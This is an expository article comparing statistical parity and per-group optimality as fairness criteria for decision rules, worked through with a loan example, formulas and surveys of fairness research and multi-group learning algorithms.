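# Statistical parity and per-group optimality as definitions of algorithmic fairness

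## Predictions, decisions and groups: the background

Statistical parity and per-group optimality are two definitions of fairness for rules that decide who receives something, such as a loan, a job interview or release before trial. Statistical parity requires a rule to select the same share of every group. Per-group optimality requires it to be as accurate for each group as the best rule available for that group. One rule can satisfy both definitions if the groups are alike in everything that bears on the prediction. But the definitions require different rules if the groups' recorded outcomes differ, whether because of past discrimination, unequal wealth, patchy record-keeping or anything else.

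The argument draws on moral philosophy and on discrimination law, but people on every side of it use a small technical vocabulary from statistics.

### From a score to a decision

A classifier is a rule that turns information about a person into a yes or no decision, usually in two steps. First, a statistical model fitted to past cases gives the person a score, which is the estimated probability of an outcome such as repaying a loan. The decision-maker then says yes to everyone whose score is at or above a threshold. American consumer credit works roughly like this. Lenders rate applicants with FICO scores, which run from 300 to 850, and *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard lecture notes (de Raaij, 2026), gives 620 as a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. That score corresponds to a default rate of 18%.

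*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), by Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues, distinguishes the true risk, which is the probability of the outcome for people with given characteristics, from the risk score, which is an estimate of that probability.

The model learns from records to predict a recorded outcome, called the label, which may differ from what the decision-maker cares about. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018), a catalogue of the choices behind such systems, gives two examples. Courts care about crime but often record arrests, so people whom the police arrest more readily look more criminal in the data. Some credit records cover only loans from formal banks, which understates how reliably people repay in immigrant communities that have relied on informal lending. Even carefully kept records can't show whether a refused applicant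 would have repaid, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose recorded outcome is positive. The groups studied are mostly protected groups, whose members share a trait, such as race or sex, that discrimination law restricts as a basis for decisions. Formal work tends to compare two groups along one trait at a time, which can miss discrimination against people with a particular combination of traits. Mitchell and colleagues describe employment lawsuits that Black women lost because they could not show discrimination against either women in general or Black people in general.

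A yes-or-no decision about a yes-or-no outcome can turn out in four ways. In lending, a true positive is an approved applicant who repays, and a false positive is an approved applicant who defaults. A false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a true negative is a refused applicant who would have defaulted. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, warns that models of default risk commonly treat default as the positive outcome, which swaps the two kinds of error. In the loan example below, the positive outcome is always repayment.

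A loss is the number that says how bad each kind of error is, and the threshold follows from it. Suppose that a false positive costs the lender $c_{FP}$, a false negative costs $c_{FN}$, and correct decisions cost nothing. For an applicant who repays with probability $p$, approval has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ and refusal has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. Approval is at least as cheap whenever

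$$p \ \ge\ \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If a default costs four times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid, it is 0.8. Likewise, a cutoff at an 18% default rate would suit a lender for whom a default is about four and a half times as bad as turning away a good customer, though lenders may not have chosen their cutoffs this way. The formula does not include a group's size or base rate.

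Mitchell and colleagues identify three assumptions behind adding up losses person by person. The first is that each decision can be evaluated separately, although refusing a loan to one member of a family may affect whether another can repay. The second is that people can be treated symmetrically, so that refusing a loan for a degree counts the same as refusing one for a holiday home. The third is that all decisions are simultaneous, so the total does not account for people changing their behaviour in response to the rule.

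### The loan example

Two groups, A and B, have 1,000 loan applicants each. Every applicant falls into one of three score bands, with repayment probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. These probabilities are the same in both groups, so 60% of applicants with a score of 0.6 repay, whether they are in A or B. The groups differ only in how many people are in each band.

| Score | Applicants in A | Repayers among them | Applicants in B | Repayers among them |
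|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 450 | 200 | 180 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 300 | 180 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 500 | 150 |
| All | 1,000 | 690 | 1,000 | 510 |

The base rates are therefore 69% in A and 51% in B. A lender who counts both errors equally approves every score of at least 0.5, which means the top two bands. That gives 800 approvals in A and 500 in B, with these results:

| Outcome | A | B |
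|---|---|---|
| Approved and repays (true positive) | 630 | 360 |
| Approved and defaults (false positive) | 170 | 140 |
| Refused, would have repaid (false negative) | 60 | 150 |
| Refused, would have defaulted (true negative) | 140 | 350 |

At a cost of one per error, the lender's loss is 230 in A and 290 in B.

The example is simpler than real lending. Its scores equal the true probabilities, its label is exactly what the lender cares about, and its table includes repayment outcomes for refused applicants, which no real lender observes. The example also does not explain why B has fewer people in the top band. A history of exclusion from well-paid work could produce these figures, and so could a difference in average age. The moral assessment may well depend on which of these is the cause.

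### Where such rules decide

Credit has the longest record of algorithmic decisions made under anti-discrimination law. United States law has forbidden discrimination in credit for nearly 50 years, and for most of that time lenders have used algorithmic systems to decide who gets credit and on what terms. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors involved in American lending. Every interviewee who worked at a lender subject to these laws described a dedicated fair lending unit. Because the interviewees were people willing to talk about compliance, the interviews are better evidence that other lenders do this work than of how well they do it.

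Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of American non-federal acute care hospitals used predictive models in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. These figures come from a national survey that about half of the hospitals answered. The most common use was to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. In 2024, 74% of the hospitals with such models checked at least some of them for bias, and 57% checked most or all of them.

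Before a trial, a model may estimate whether an arrested person will commit a crime or miss a court date if released, and a judge uses the estimate to help decide whether to detain them. Employers screen job applicants with similar tools. New York City has required bias audits of these hiring tools since July 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. That investigation is mainly about a model that Amsterdam hoped would pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The model computed a risk score from 15 features of the applicant, and the city sent every application above 0.56 to an investigator. Its label, "investigation-worthy", came from earlier caseworkers' judgements, and the city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. A yes from this model is a burden on the applicant,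 whereas a yes in lending is usually a benefit.

Formal criteria of fairness are older than this software. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces them to the years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, when American psychologists asked whether admission and hiring tests discriminated. In 1966 Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination in employment as unequal chances of being hired for people with equal chances of succeeding in the job. Within ten years researchers on testing had written down most of the group criteria now in use, and by the end of the 1970s they had largely dropped the subject without agreeing on a criterion.

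Computer scientists took up the subject again from about 2011. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) names statistical parity and equalized odds as two constraints with which the new field began. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. A public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, brought the subject to a wider audience. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) collected 692 papers on bias in AI, of which 53 date from 2021 and 156 from 2025. They selected the papers from several databases, so the counts are better evidence that research grew than of exactly how fast it grew.

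### Scores, decisions and consequences

In the older debate, the psychologist Robert Thorndike argued that a judgement of fairness should concern "fair use of the test scores, rather than … the scores themselves", as Hutchinson and Mitchell report. A test can be fair even if a college uses it unfairly, and the reverse is also possible. This distinction is still useful, and it applies equally to a credit score and the lending policy that uses it. Lending also has a later stage, when the borrower either repays the loan or does not. A criterion of fairness can constrain the score, the policy or the repayment outcome.

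A fairness criterion on scores needs no threshold. The usual example is calibration within groups, which requires that in every group, the share of people with a given score who have the outcome equals that score. The loan example meets this criterion by construction, before the lender has approved anyone.

Whether decisions meet a fairness criterion depends on the threshold, even when the scores stay the same. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves 80% of A and 50% of B. With a threshold of 0.8, it approves 50% of A and 20% of B. With a threshold of 0.3, it approves everybody, so the selection rates are equal and statistical parity holds. Statistical parity and per-group optimality both apply to decisions, but checking statistical parity requires only the selection rates, while checking per-group optimality also requires the labels and a loss.

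The consequences of a decision are harder to assess, because the lender's loss covers what the decision costs the lender but not the borrower's interests. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) therefore specifies the decision-maker's utility separately from that of the people affected, and each requires its own value judgement. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) built a simple model of the difference in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default, while a refused applicant's score stays the same. They measure the change in a group's average score.

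If repayment raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and default lowers it by 100, approving someone in the top band of the loan example raises that person's score by 35 points on average ($0.9 \times 50 - 0.1 \times 100$). Approving someone in the middle band lowers it by 10. Approving the middle band is optimal under the lender's loss function, but it lowers the average score of those 300 people in each group. Across all 1,000 applicants in each group, the average rises by 14.5 points in A and 4 in B. If the lender had approved only the top band, the averages would have risen by 17.5 and 7. Group B would have had 300 fewer loans and a better average credit score. Whether that is good for B depends on what the loans were for, which a credit score does not measure.

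Liu and colleagues proved that requiring equal selection rates or equal true positive rates can improve a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the score distribution and on how much a default lowers a borrower's score. Their experiments with 2003 FICO data agreed with the theory, but the model covers a single round of lending and leaves out any harm from refusal itself. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) argues more broadly that the standard criteria count only the immediate effect of each decision and so give the future zero weight. Later effects are harder to measure. A lender can count its approvals the day it makes them, but measuring their effects on people takes years and requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

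In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) let the same applicants return after the first round of decisions. They compare lending policies that give different weights to fairness, each a best available compromise on the original data. Under certain conditions, a fairer policy can turn out at least as good for both lender and applicants once it has changed the population, so a trade-off measured before a system goes into use may disappear afterwards. They also found that a lender whose loss counts only errors can gain while its applicants become worse off. In the loan example, approving an applicant with a repayment probability of 0.6 gives an expected 0.4 errors. If that applicant defaults and returns a year later with a probability of 0.3, the lender refuses, and the expected error is 0.3. The lender's loss has fallen because the applicant is worse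 off and easier to predict.

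## What statistical parity demands

Write $D=1$ for a yes and $A$ for a person's group. Statistical parity then requires

$$P(D=1 \mid A=a) \;=\; P(D=1 \mid A=b) \quad \text{for all groups } a \text{ and } b.$$

The lender in the loan example approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B, so the lending rule fails.

Statistical parity is equivalent to requiring that each group's share of the approvals equal its share of the applicants, as Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak prove in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026). A and B each supply half of the applicants, but A receives 800 of the 1,300 approvals, or 62%, so a guess that an approved applicant belongs to A is right more often than not. Under parity, the outcome reveals nothing about an applicant's group, as Dwork, Hardt and colleagues observed in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011).

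### Measuring the gap

Real selection rates almost never match exactly, so auditors measure how far apart they are. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, keeps the criterion, which a rule either meets or fails, apart from the metrics that measure the shortfall. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, give the two usual tests. If $b$ is the group with the lower rate, they are

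$$P(D=1 \mid A=a) - P(D=1 \mid A=b) \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{P(D=1 \mid A=b)}{P(D=1 \mid A=a)} \ge \tau .$$

A common value for $\tau$ is 0.8, from the four-fifths rule of thumb in American employment law. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) describes the rule as parity with some leeway. The loan example has a difference of 0.30 and a ratio of 0.625.

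The difference and ratio tests can disagree. At a threshold of 0.8, with approval rates of 50% and 20%, the difference is still 0.30, but the ratio drops to 0.4. Morgan and Pass (2019), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, imagine a rule that selects 1% of one group at random and nobody else. The difference is only 0.01, but the ratio of the larger rate to the smaller is infinite. They were discussing error rates, but the arithmetic is the same for selection rates, which makes the ratio the better test when places are scarce. When nearly everyone is approved, a ratio of approval rates can hide a large gap in refusal rates. Approval rates of 99% and 95% give a ratio of 0.96, although the second group is refused five times as often.

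Parity can also apply to scores. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) distinguishes "strong" parity, under which every group has the same distribution of scores, from "weak" parity, under which only the averages need to match. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.6, while half of the other group scores 0.9 and half scores 0.3. The averages are equal, but a lender with a threshold of 0.8 approves half of the second group and none of the first. Only strong parity guarantees equal selection rates at every common threshold.

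### Parity among people who are alike

Conditional statistical parity compares only people who share certain legitimate traits, $L$:

$$P(D=1 \mid L=\ell, A=a) \;=\; P(D=1 \mid L=\ell, A=b) \quad \text{for every value } \ell.$$

Baumann traces the idea to papers by Kamiran and colleagues in 2013 and Corbett-Davies and colleagues in 2017. If the score band is a legitimate trait, the lender passes perfectly, because everyone in the top two bands gets a loan and nobody in the bottom band does, regardless of group.

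A lender can satisfy plain parity and still violate the conditional version. Suppose it also approves 300 of the 500 people in B's bottom band. Both groups now have an approval rate of 80%, but a bottom-band applicant has a 60% chance of a loan in B and no chance in A. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) objects to plain parity in cases like this, where an unprotected trait justifies different approval rates, because equal rates may discriminate against qualified candidates. The paper's objection applies only if the trait is not merely a proxy for the protected one.

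Whether a rule satisfies conditional parity depends largely on which traits are listed as legitimate. A rule that uses only the listed traits satisfies it automatically, so a lender free to list every input would always pass. Income seems a legitimate trait for a loan decision, but postcode mostly does not in a segregated city.

### No label in the formula

These definitions don't use the label, so an auditor can check plain parity even in lending, where the outcomes of refused applicants are missing. Bargh and colleagues, at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, describe several uses of parity in the Netherlands, including a study of whether students who received government grants were entitled to them. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asks for the same comparison when an organisation uses profiling to pick people for closer investigation.

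Because statistical parity doesn't use outcome labels, it doesn't measure mistakes. Bargh and colleagues imagine a bank that preselects mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, of whom 2,000 would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, of whom 200 would. The bank could select 30% of each group by lottery. It could also use a model that selects 30% of each group, including 70% of the good borrowers in both, but also 10% of the bad borrowers among experienced workers and 26% among young ones. Both methods satisfy parity, so an auditor who sees only selection rates cannot tell them apart.

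A perfect predictor, by contrast, can violate statistical parity. A lender who knew who would repay, and approved exactly those people, would approve 69% of A and 51% of B, a ratio of 0.74. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) proves a similar general result for scores. In each group, the best possible score has an average equal to the group's base rate, so its average departure from parity equals the average distance between the groups' base rates and the overall rate, which is 0.09 in the loan example. Any score nearly as accurate must have nearly as large a gap. Morgan and Pass make the point with COMPAS, the reoffending score. In the data they cite, 56% of Black defendants and 42% of white defendants reoffended, so one would expect an informative score to be higher on average for Black defendants.

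How much this counts against parity depends on the label, because a "perfect" predictor is one that matches the records perfectly. Suppose 180 more people in B would repay than the records show, because they borrow from informal lenders whose loans are not reported to the credit bureau. The true base rate in B would then be 69%, the same as in A, so correct decisions would satisfy parity, and the "perfect" rule would turn away 180 good borrowers. If the records are right, however, equal rates require the lender to make avoidable errors. The lender cannot tell from selection rates alone whether the records are right. Bargh and colleagues consider it reasonable to trust repayment as a label, but urge caution with labels that come from past human judgements, such as hiring decisions.

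### The right number of the wrong people

Parity fixes how many people a rule selects from each group but not which ones, and Dwork and colleagues' best-known objections rest on this fact. Suppose the lender approves the 500 people in A's top band and the 500 people in B's bottom band. The approval rate is 50% in both groups, but 450 borrowers repay in A and only 150 in B. B's 70% default rate gives a lender who wanted to stop lending to B an excuse to do so. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. It can happen without malice, since if the lender chose B's borrowers at random, about 255 of the 500 would repay, still far fewer than in A. They mention a milder version in hiring, where some firms make sure to interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest. Their source for this is a private communication, so it shows little about how common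 the practice is.

Ignorance can cause similar harm. In another of their examples, one culture steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. An employer who doesn't know this and looks for talent among people with a background in economics may hire from both groups at equal rates but still pick the wrong members of the first group.

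A rule can also satisfy statistical parity for a group while singling out some of its members. Suppose that HIV-positive people are a protected group and an advertiser wants to reach those who have AIDS. The advertiser can show them the advertisement and withhold it from other HIV-positive people, while keeping the group's overall rate equal to everyone else's.

These examples show that a rule can satisfy parity and still be plainly unfair, but not that a fair rule may have unequal rates. Someone who regards parity as one of several requirements can therefore accept every example. The perfect predictor is the harder case for that person. Dwork and colleagues themselves credit parity with an advantage over deleting race or sex from the data. Browsing history or a postcode may reveal the deleted trait, but parity applies to the decisions, so a lender cannot get around it by finding a substitute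 for the trait.

### Equal by race, equal by sex

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, showed how badly parity can fail for combinations of traits. Take a population divided evenly by race and, within each race, by sex, and a rule that selects all Black men and all white women:

| Selection rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
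| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares races and sexes separately can find statistical parity even when the decision rule rejects every Black woman. Black women have lost employment lawsuits that had the same structure.

The obvious remedy is to check the combinations too, but there are a great many of them. Eighteen yes-or-no traits give 262,144. Nor can an auditor demand parity for every conceivable set of people, since the set of everyone refused has a selection rate of zero under any rule. Kearns and colleagues therefore require approximate parity across a large but structured family of subgroups, defined by protected traits. For each subgroup $g$,

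$$P(g)\,\bigl|\,P(D=1) - P(D=1 \mid g)\,\bigr| \;\le\; \gamma ,$$

where $P(g)$ is the subgroup's share of the population. Black women in the table score $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$, a large violation. But the weighting by size has an awkward result. With an overall selection rate of 50% and $\gamma = 0.01$, a rule could refuse every member of a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population and still pass, because $0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005$. Kearns and colleagues include the weight because small samples give unreliable estimates. That is a good statistical reason, though it leaves the smallest minorities with the least protection.

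They also proved that searching for a violation is equivalent to the standard learning problem of predicting the decisions from protected traits alone. In the table, race and sex together predict every decision, which exposes the rule. On standard assumptions about computation, no fast method finds the violation in every possible dataset, but ordinary learning methods often work well. In their experiments on real data, standard training produced such violations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a 2019 follow-up in which common methods for making models fairer often equalized rates for single traits but left substantial gaps for combinations of traits.

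### A rate among whom?

Every selection rate has a denominator, and the definition does not supply it. In the hiring example of Hertweck and colleagues it is the people who apply. For Bargh and colleagues it is whatever records enter the model. Other choices can change the verdict or even reverse it. Suppose that the lender's town has 4,000 adults in A and 2,000 in B. The same 800 and 500 approvals then give these rates:

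| Population | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Adult residents | 20% | 25% |
| Applicants | 80% | 50% |
| Applicants with a score of at least 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

B has a lower approval rate than A among applicants but a higher one among residents, because its members are more likely to apply. Among applicants whom the lender considers qualified, the rates are equal, and this comparison is the same as conditional parity. If "qualified" instead means people who would repay, the lender approves 630 of 690 in A (91%) and 360 of 510 in B (71%). That comparison uses the label, so requiring equality there is a different criterion, equal true positive rates.

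Applicants are the usual choice, partly because data on them are readily available. But the decision-maker can influence who applies. If the lender discouraged 375 of the 500 people in B's bottom band from applying, B would have 625 applicants and 500 approvals, a rate of 80%. The lender would reach parity without making any more loans. A lender who advertised in B's neighbourhoods and attracted more high-risk applicants would look less fair by this measure. One safeguard is to treat advertising as a decision too, and compare the rates at which residents of each group see the offer. Dwork and colleagues considered such a case, in which a credit card company used tracking data to choose which cards to show visitors to its website.

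### Quotas and the final workforce

A quota reserves a number or share of places for a group. The lender could meet a quota of 500 loans for B today and still fail parity. If B's applicants doubled to 2,000, the same quota would mean an approval rate of 25%. Parity sets no fixed number of approvals, and a lender can satisfy it by approving everybody or nobody. The two differ little, however, when places are limited and the applicants are already known. With 1,000 loans and two equal pools, parity requires 500 loans for each group, as a proportional quota would. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that when groups differ greatly in the relevant traits, imposing parity corresponds to preferential treatment.

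A firm can hire men and women at equal rates without having a workforce that mirrors the population. If 800 men and 200 women apply and the firm hires 10% of each group, it hires 80 men and 20 women. This satisfies statistical parity even if women make up half of the town. If the firm already had 1,000 employees, 100 of them women, these hires raise the share of women only from 10% to about 11%. The composition of the workforce depends on who applies, who accepts an offer and who stays, as well as on the hiring rule.

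### Similar people, similar treatment

Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in place of parity, compares people instead of groups. It needs a measure $d(x,y)$ of how different two people are for the task at hand, from 0 for no difference up to 1. If $M(x)$ is person $x$'s chance of a yes, the requirement is

$$|M(x) - M(y)| \;\le\; d(x,y) \quad \text{for every two people } x \text{ and } y.$$

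If the distance between two loan applicants is the difference in their repayment probabilities, the lender's cutoff violates individual fairness inside each group. Applicants at 0.6 and 0.3 are only 0.3 apart, but their approval probabilities are 1 and 0. A partly random rule could comply by approving the three bands with probabilities of 1, 0.7 and 0.4. This rule would approve 79% of A and 61% of B.

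That gap of 18 points is the largest that any individually fair rule can produce here. Dwork and colleagues proved that the limit is the "earthmover distance" between the groups, the least total movement needed to turn one group's distribution into the other's. Turning A into B means moving 30% of A's members from the top band to the bottom, a distance of 0.6, and $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$. Individual fairness therefore ensures parity when the groups' distributions are alike. Parity does not ensure individual fairness, however. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a hiring sample in which the rate is 0.33 for both men and women, yet some pairs of candidates are treated more differently than their qualifications warrant.

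Individual fairness can also fail to protect a group. Suppose that a protected group is 10% of the population, and that nine-tenths of it has low credit scores, along with an equal number of other people. A hostile company could show an insulting advertisement to everyone with a low score. This would drive away 90% of the protected group and only 10% of everyone else, while treating similar people identically. Another difficulty is that someone has to choose the distance measure, which defines who counts as similar. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they expect it to be only society's best current approximation.

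For groups that are far apart, they also propose combining parity between the groups with individual fairness within each. Members of one group are matched as closely as possible to members of the other, and each person in B receives the treatment of their matches in A, so the lender can no longer fill B's places with the group's weakest applicants. But two people with the same score may have different chances if they belong to different groups.

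## What per-group optimality demands

"Per-group optimality" is a description, not an established term. Researchers study the idea mainly as multi-group learning, and they call rules trained separately for each group "decoupled classifiers". Rothblum and Yona's *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability* (2021) first stated the idea formally.

Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the list of groups that matter and $\mathcal{H}$ a set of rules for comparison. If $L(f \mid g)$ is the average loss of rule $f$ among the members of group $g$, the rule satisfies per-group optimality when

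$$L(f \mid g) \;\le\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} L(h \mid g) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every group } g \text{ in } \mathcal{G}.$$

Each group has its own minimum, so the benchmarks for A and B may be different rules, and $f$ has to match each one on its own group. The definition allows a margin $\varepsilon$ because the best rule can't be learned exactly from limited data. It rules out needlessly poor performance on one group, which an overall average can hide. As Deng and Hsu point out in *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (2024), a model with 95% accuracy overall may be right only half the time for a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population.

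### Best by what measure?

The best rule depends on the loss, the label, the features and the set $\mathcal{H}$. In the loan example, approving the top two bands is optimal if both errors cost the same. If a default costs four times as much as the other error, this rule is optimal in neither group. A label that understates how reliably group B repays can also change which rule is best.

The choice of $\mathcal{H}$ can make the criterion almost trivial to satisfy. Suppose the lender ignores credit scores and compares itself with only two rules, approving everybody and refusing everybody. Approving everybody errs on 31% of A and 49% of B, while refusing everybody errs on 69% and 51%, so approving everybody is "optimal" in both groups. Using the scores could cut the errors to 23% and 29%. Rothblum and Yona warn that a decision-maker who wanted to discriminate could exploit this by filling $\mathcal{H}$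 with rules that work badly for one group or by deleting the features that identify the group. They conclude that the choice of groups and benchmark rules needs separate scrutiny.

### One rule that is best for every group

It isn't obvious that a single rule can be best for women, for group B and for women in group B all at once. But for ordinary losses one always exists. Suppose the lender knew the true probability of repayment for every full description of a person, group membership included. For each description it could then choose the decision with the lower expected loss. Call this rule $f^*$. A group's loss is the average of its members' losses, and each member's expected loss is already as low as any rule using these descriptions can make it. The average is therefore as low as possible too:

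$$L(f^* \mid g) \;=\; E\Bigl[\,\min_{d}\, E[\ell(d,Y) \mid X] \;\Big|\; X \in g\Bigr] \;\le\; L(h \mid g),$$

where $X$ is the description, $Y$ the outcome and $\ell(d,Y)$ the loss from decision $d$. Nothing in the argument depends on which group $g$ is. Overlap causes no conflict either, because the best decision for a given woman in B is the same whether one is averaging over women or over B.

The same true probabilities are also enough to find the best decision rule for any loss function, as Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues note in *Panprediction* (2025). A cautious lender and a bold one could apply different thresholds to the same probabilities, and each would have the best rule for its own purposes in every group.

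The argument applies only to a loss that adds up person by person, and some popular measures of error do not. One example is the average of a group's false positive rate and false negative rate. Under this measure, each approved defaulter counts for more when the group has few defaulters, and the best threshold is the group's own base rate. Applicants with a repayment probability of 0.6 might belong to two overlapping groups, one with a base rate of 69% and the other with 51%. The first group's loss is lowest if the lender refuses them and the second's if it approves them, so no rule is best for both.

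Rothblum and Yona credit the impossibility for this loss to earlier work by Blum and Lykouris, and they work out how far it extends. They assume that the loss has a single best prediction for each person alone. They prove that a suitable rule exists for every choice of groups and benchmarks only if those individual predictions are also jointly best for any population. Their proof treats each person as a group and the whole population as another. If moving someone's prediction away from what is best for that person alone could lower the population's loss, no rule could suit all of these groups.

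### Optimal does not mean equal

The lender's rule in the loan example errs on 23% of group A and 29% of group B, and no rule based on the bands does better in either group. Refusing someone in the middle band raises the chance of error from 0.4 to 0.6, and approving someone in the bottom band raises it from 0.3 to 0.7. Adding group membership as an input would not help, because people with the same score are equally likely to repay in both groups.

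The six-point gap arises because B has 300 more applicants in the bottom band than A and 300 fewer in the top band. Each bottom-band applicant produces 0.3 expected errors, and each top-band applicant produces 0.1. The lender could close the gap by refusing 75 of A's top-band applicants, but this would add 60 expected errors in A and help nobody in B. It could also look for information that predicts repayment in B more accurately. That would change the features, and therefore the standard that the rule has to meet.

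### When the same signal means opposite things

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for places on a course, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and that the college knows whether each applicant has a certain signal. Half of each group has it. In A, 80% of applicants with the signal would succeed, compared with 20% of those without it. In B, these rates are reversed. The economics degree in the earlier hiring example is a signal of this kind.

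In the pooled data, 370 of the 500 people with the signal succeed, compared with 130 of the 500 without it. A rule fitted to these figures selects everyone with the signal.

| Rule | Selected in A | Selected in B | Errors in A | Errors in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with the signal | 50% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| A lottery for half of each group | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| In A those with the signal, in B those without | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

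All three rules satisfy statistical parity exactly, but only the last satisfies per-group optimality with a small margin. The pooled rule does worse for group B than a lottery would.

It fails even if $\mathcal{H}$ contains only rules that ignore the group. One such rule, which selects everyone who lacks the signal, errs on only 20% of B, and this sets the benchmark for B. No rule that ignores the group can meet both benchmarks, because its error rates in A and B always add up to 100%, so the rule that passes must come from outside $\mathcal{H}$.

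Giving a model the group as one more input may not be enough. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a signal that predicts perfectly in each group but in opposite directions. A linear rule compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. Group membership can shift the sum, but the signal keeps the same weight in both groups, so it cannot count in favour of applicants in one group and against those in the other. In the college example, a linear rule that errs on 20% of A can do no better than a 50% error rate in B, which it gets by selecting everyone in B or no one. Dwork and colleagues prove that in the worst case the best shared linear rule has a loss at least 0.25 higher than the best pair of separate ones, and that the same holds for decision trees of limited size. A tree of unlimited size avoids the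 problem by branching on the group.

### Training a rule for each group

The obvious remedy is to train separately, where the law allows it. Dwork and colleagues do so in three steps:

1. Split the training data by group.
2. Within each group, train a series of rules, each the most accurate of those that select a given number of people.
3. Choose one rule from each series so that the combination has the lowest "joint loss", a single number for the decisions in all groups together.

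If the joint loss counts only errors, each group gets its most accurate rule, which is per-group optimality on the training data. If it also includes a large enough penalty on unequal selection rates, the same procedure returns the most accurate rules that satisfy statistical parity. Smaller penalties give compromises between the two, and the designer has to state how much accuracy to give up for a given reduction in the gap between selection rates.

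In experiments on more than 40 public datasets, the method reduced the loss on many and increased it on far fewer. No protected traits were available, so the experiments used an arbitrary yes-or-no feature of each dataset instead. The results therefore test the procedure but don't show how much real social groups differ.

### People who belong to several groups

Separate training works if everyone belongs to exactly one group, but an older woman at a particular clinic belongs to at least three. One could train a rule for every combination of memberships, but many combinations would have hardly any data. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues prove in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) that this approach performs poorly when there are many groups.

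Rothblum and Yona's method first learns probabilities, then uses them to make decisions. For each pair of a group and a benchmark rule, a test checks whether these decisions have about as low a loss as the benchmark rule on a sample from the group. If outcomes followed the learned probabilities, the decisions would be the best possible and would pass. The learning procedure finds probabilities for which the tests give nearly the same results on real outcomes as on outcomes simulated from them, so the decisions also pass on real outcomes.

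Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, offer a simpler procedure called PREPEND, which builds a list of instructions:

1. Train one rule on everybody.
2. Search for a group and a benchmark rule such that the benchmark beats the current list on that group by more than the margin.
3. If there is such a pair, put "for members of this group, use this rule" at the front of the list, and search again.
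4. If there is none, stop.

In the college example, the list starts as "select those with the signal". The search finds that selecting those without it would cut B's error rate from 80% to 20%, so this becomes B's instruction. The overall error rate falls from 26% to 20%, no other pair improves on the list, and the procedure stops. When groups overlap, a new instruction for older people may increase errors among women, which a later round has to correct. The process can't return to an earlier list, because every round lowers the overall training loss by at least the group's share of the population times the margin.

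An auditor can also use the search step to check a lender. Finding a better rule for one group is enough to show that the lender has violated the criterion, but showing that it has complied requires searching all of $\mathcal{H}$. A real lender's records lack the outcomes of refused applicants, so the auditor may not be able to evaluate a rule that would have approved them.

### How much data it takes

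PREPEND is easy to read but needs a lot of data. Tosh and Hsu's other method treats each pair of a group and a rule as an "expert" that is active only for members of that group. It goes through the training examples one at a time and gives more weight to experts that have done well on their group. This method needs less data, but the resulting rule chooses among experts at random, so two identical applicants may get different decisions. It also has to keep a weight for every pair, which is impossible when $\mathcal{H}$ is very large.

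In *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (October 2026), Okoroafor removes the need for these weights. The algorithm repeatedly calls a standard training routine, which finds the pair of group and rule that best fits weighted data. It can also produce a rule that uses no randomness if a computer can put all possible inputs in order.

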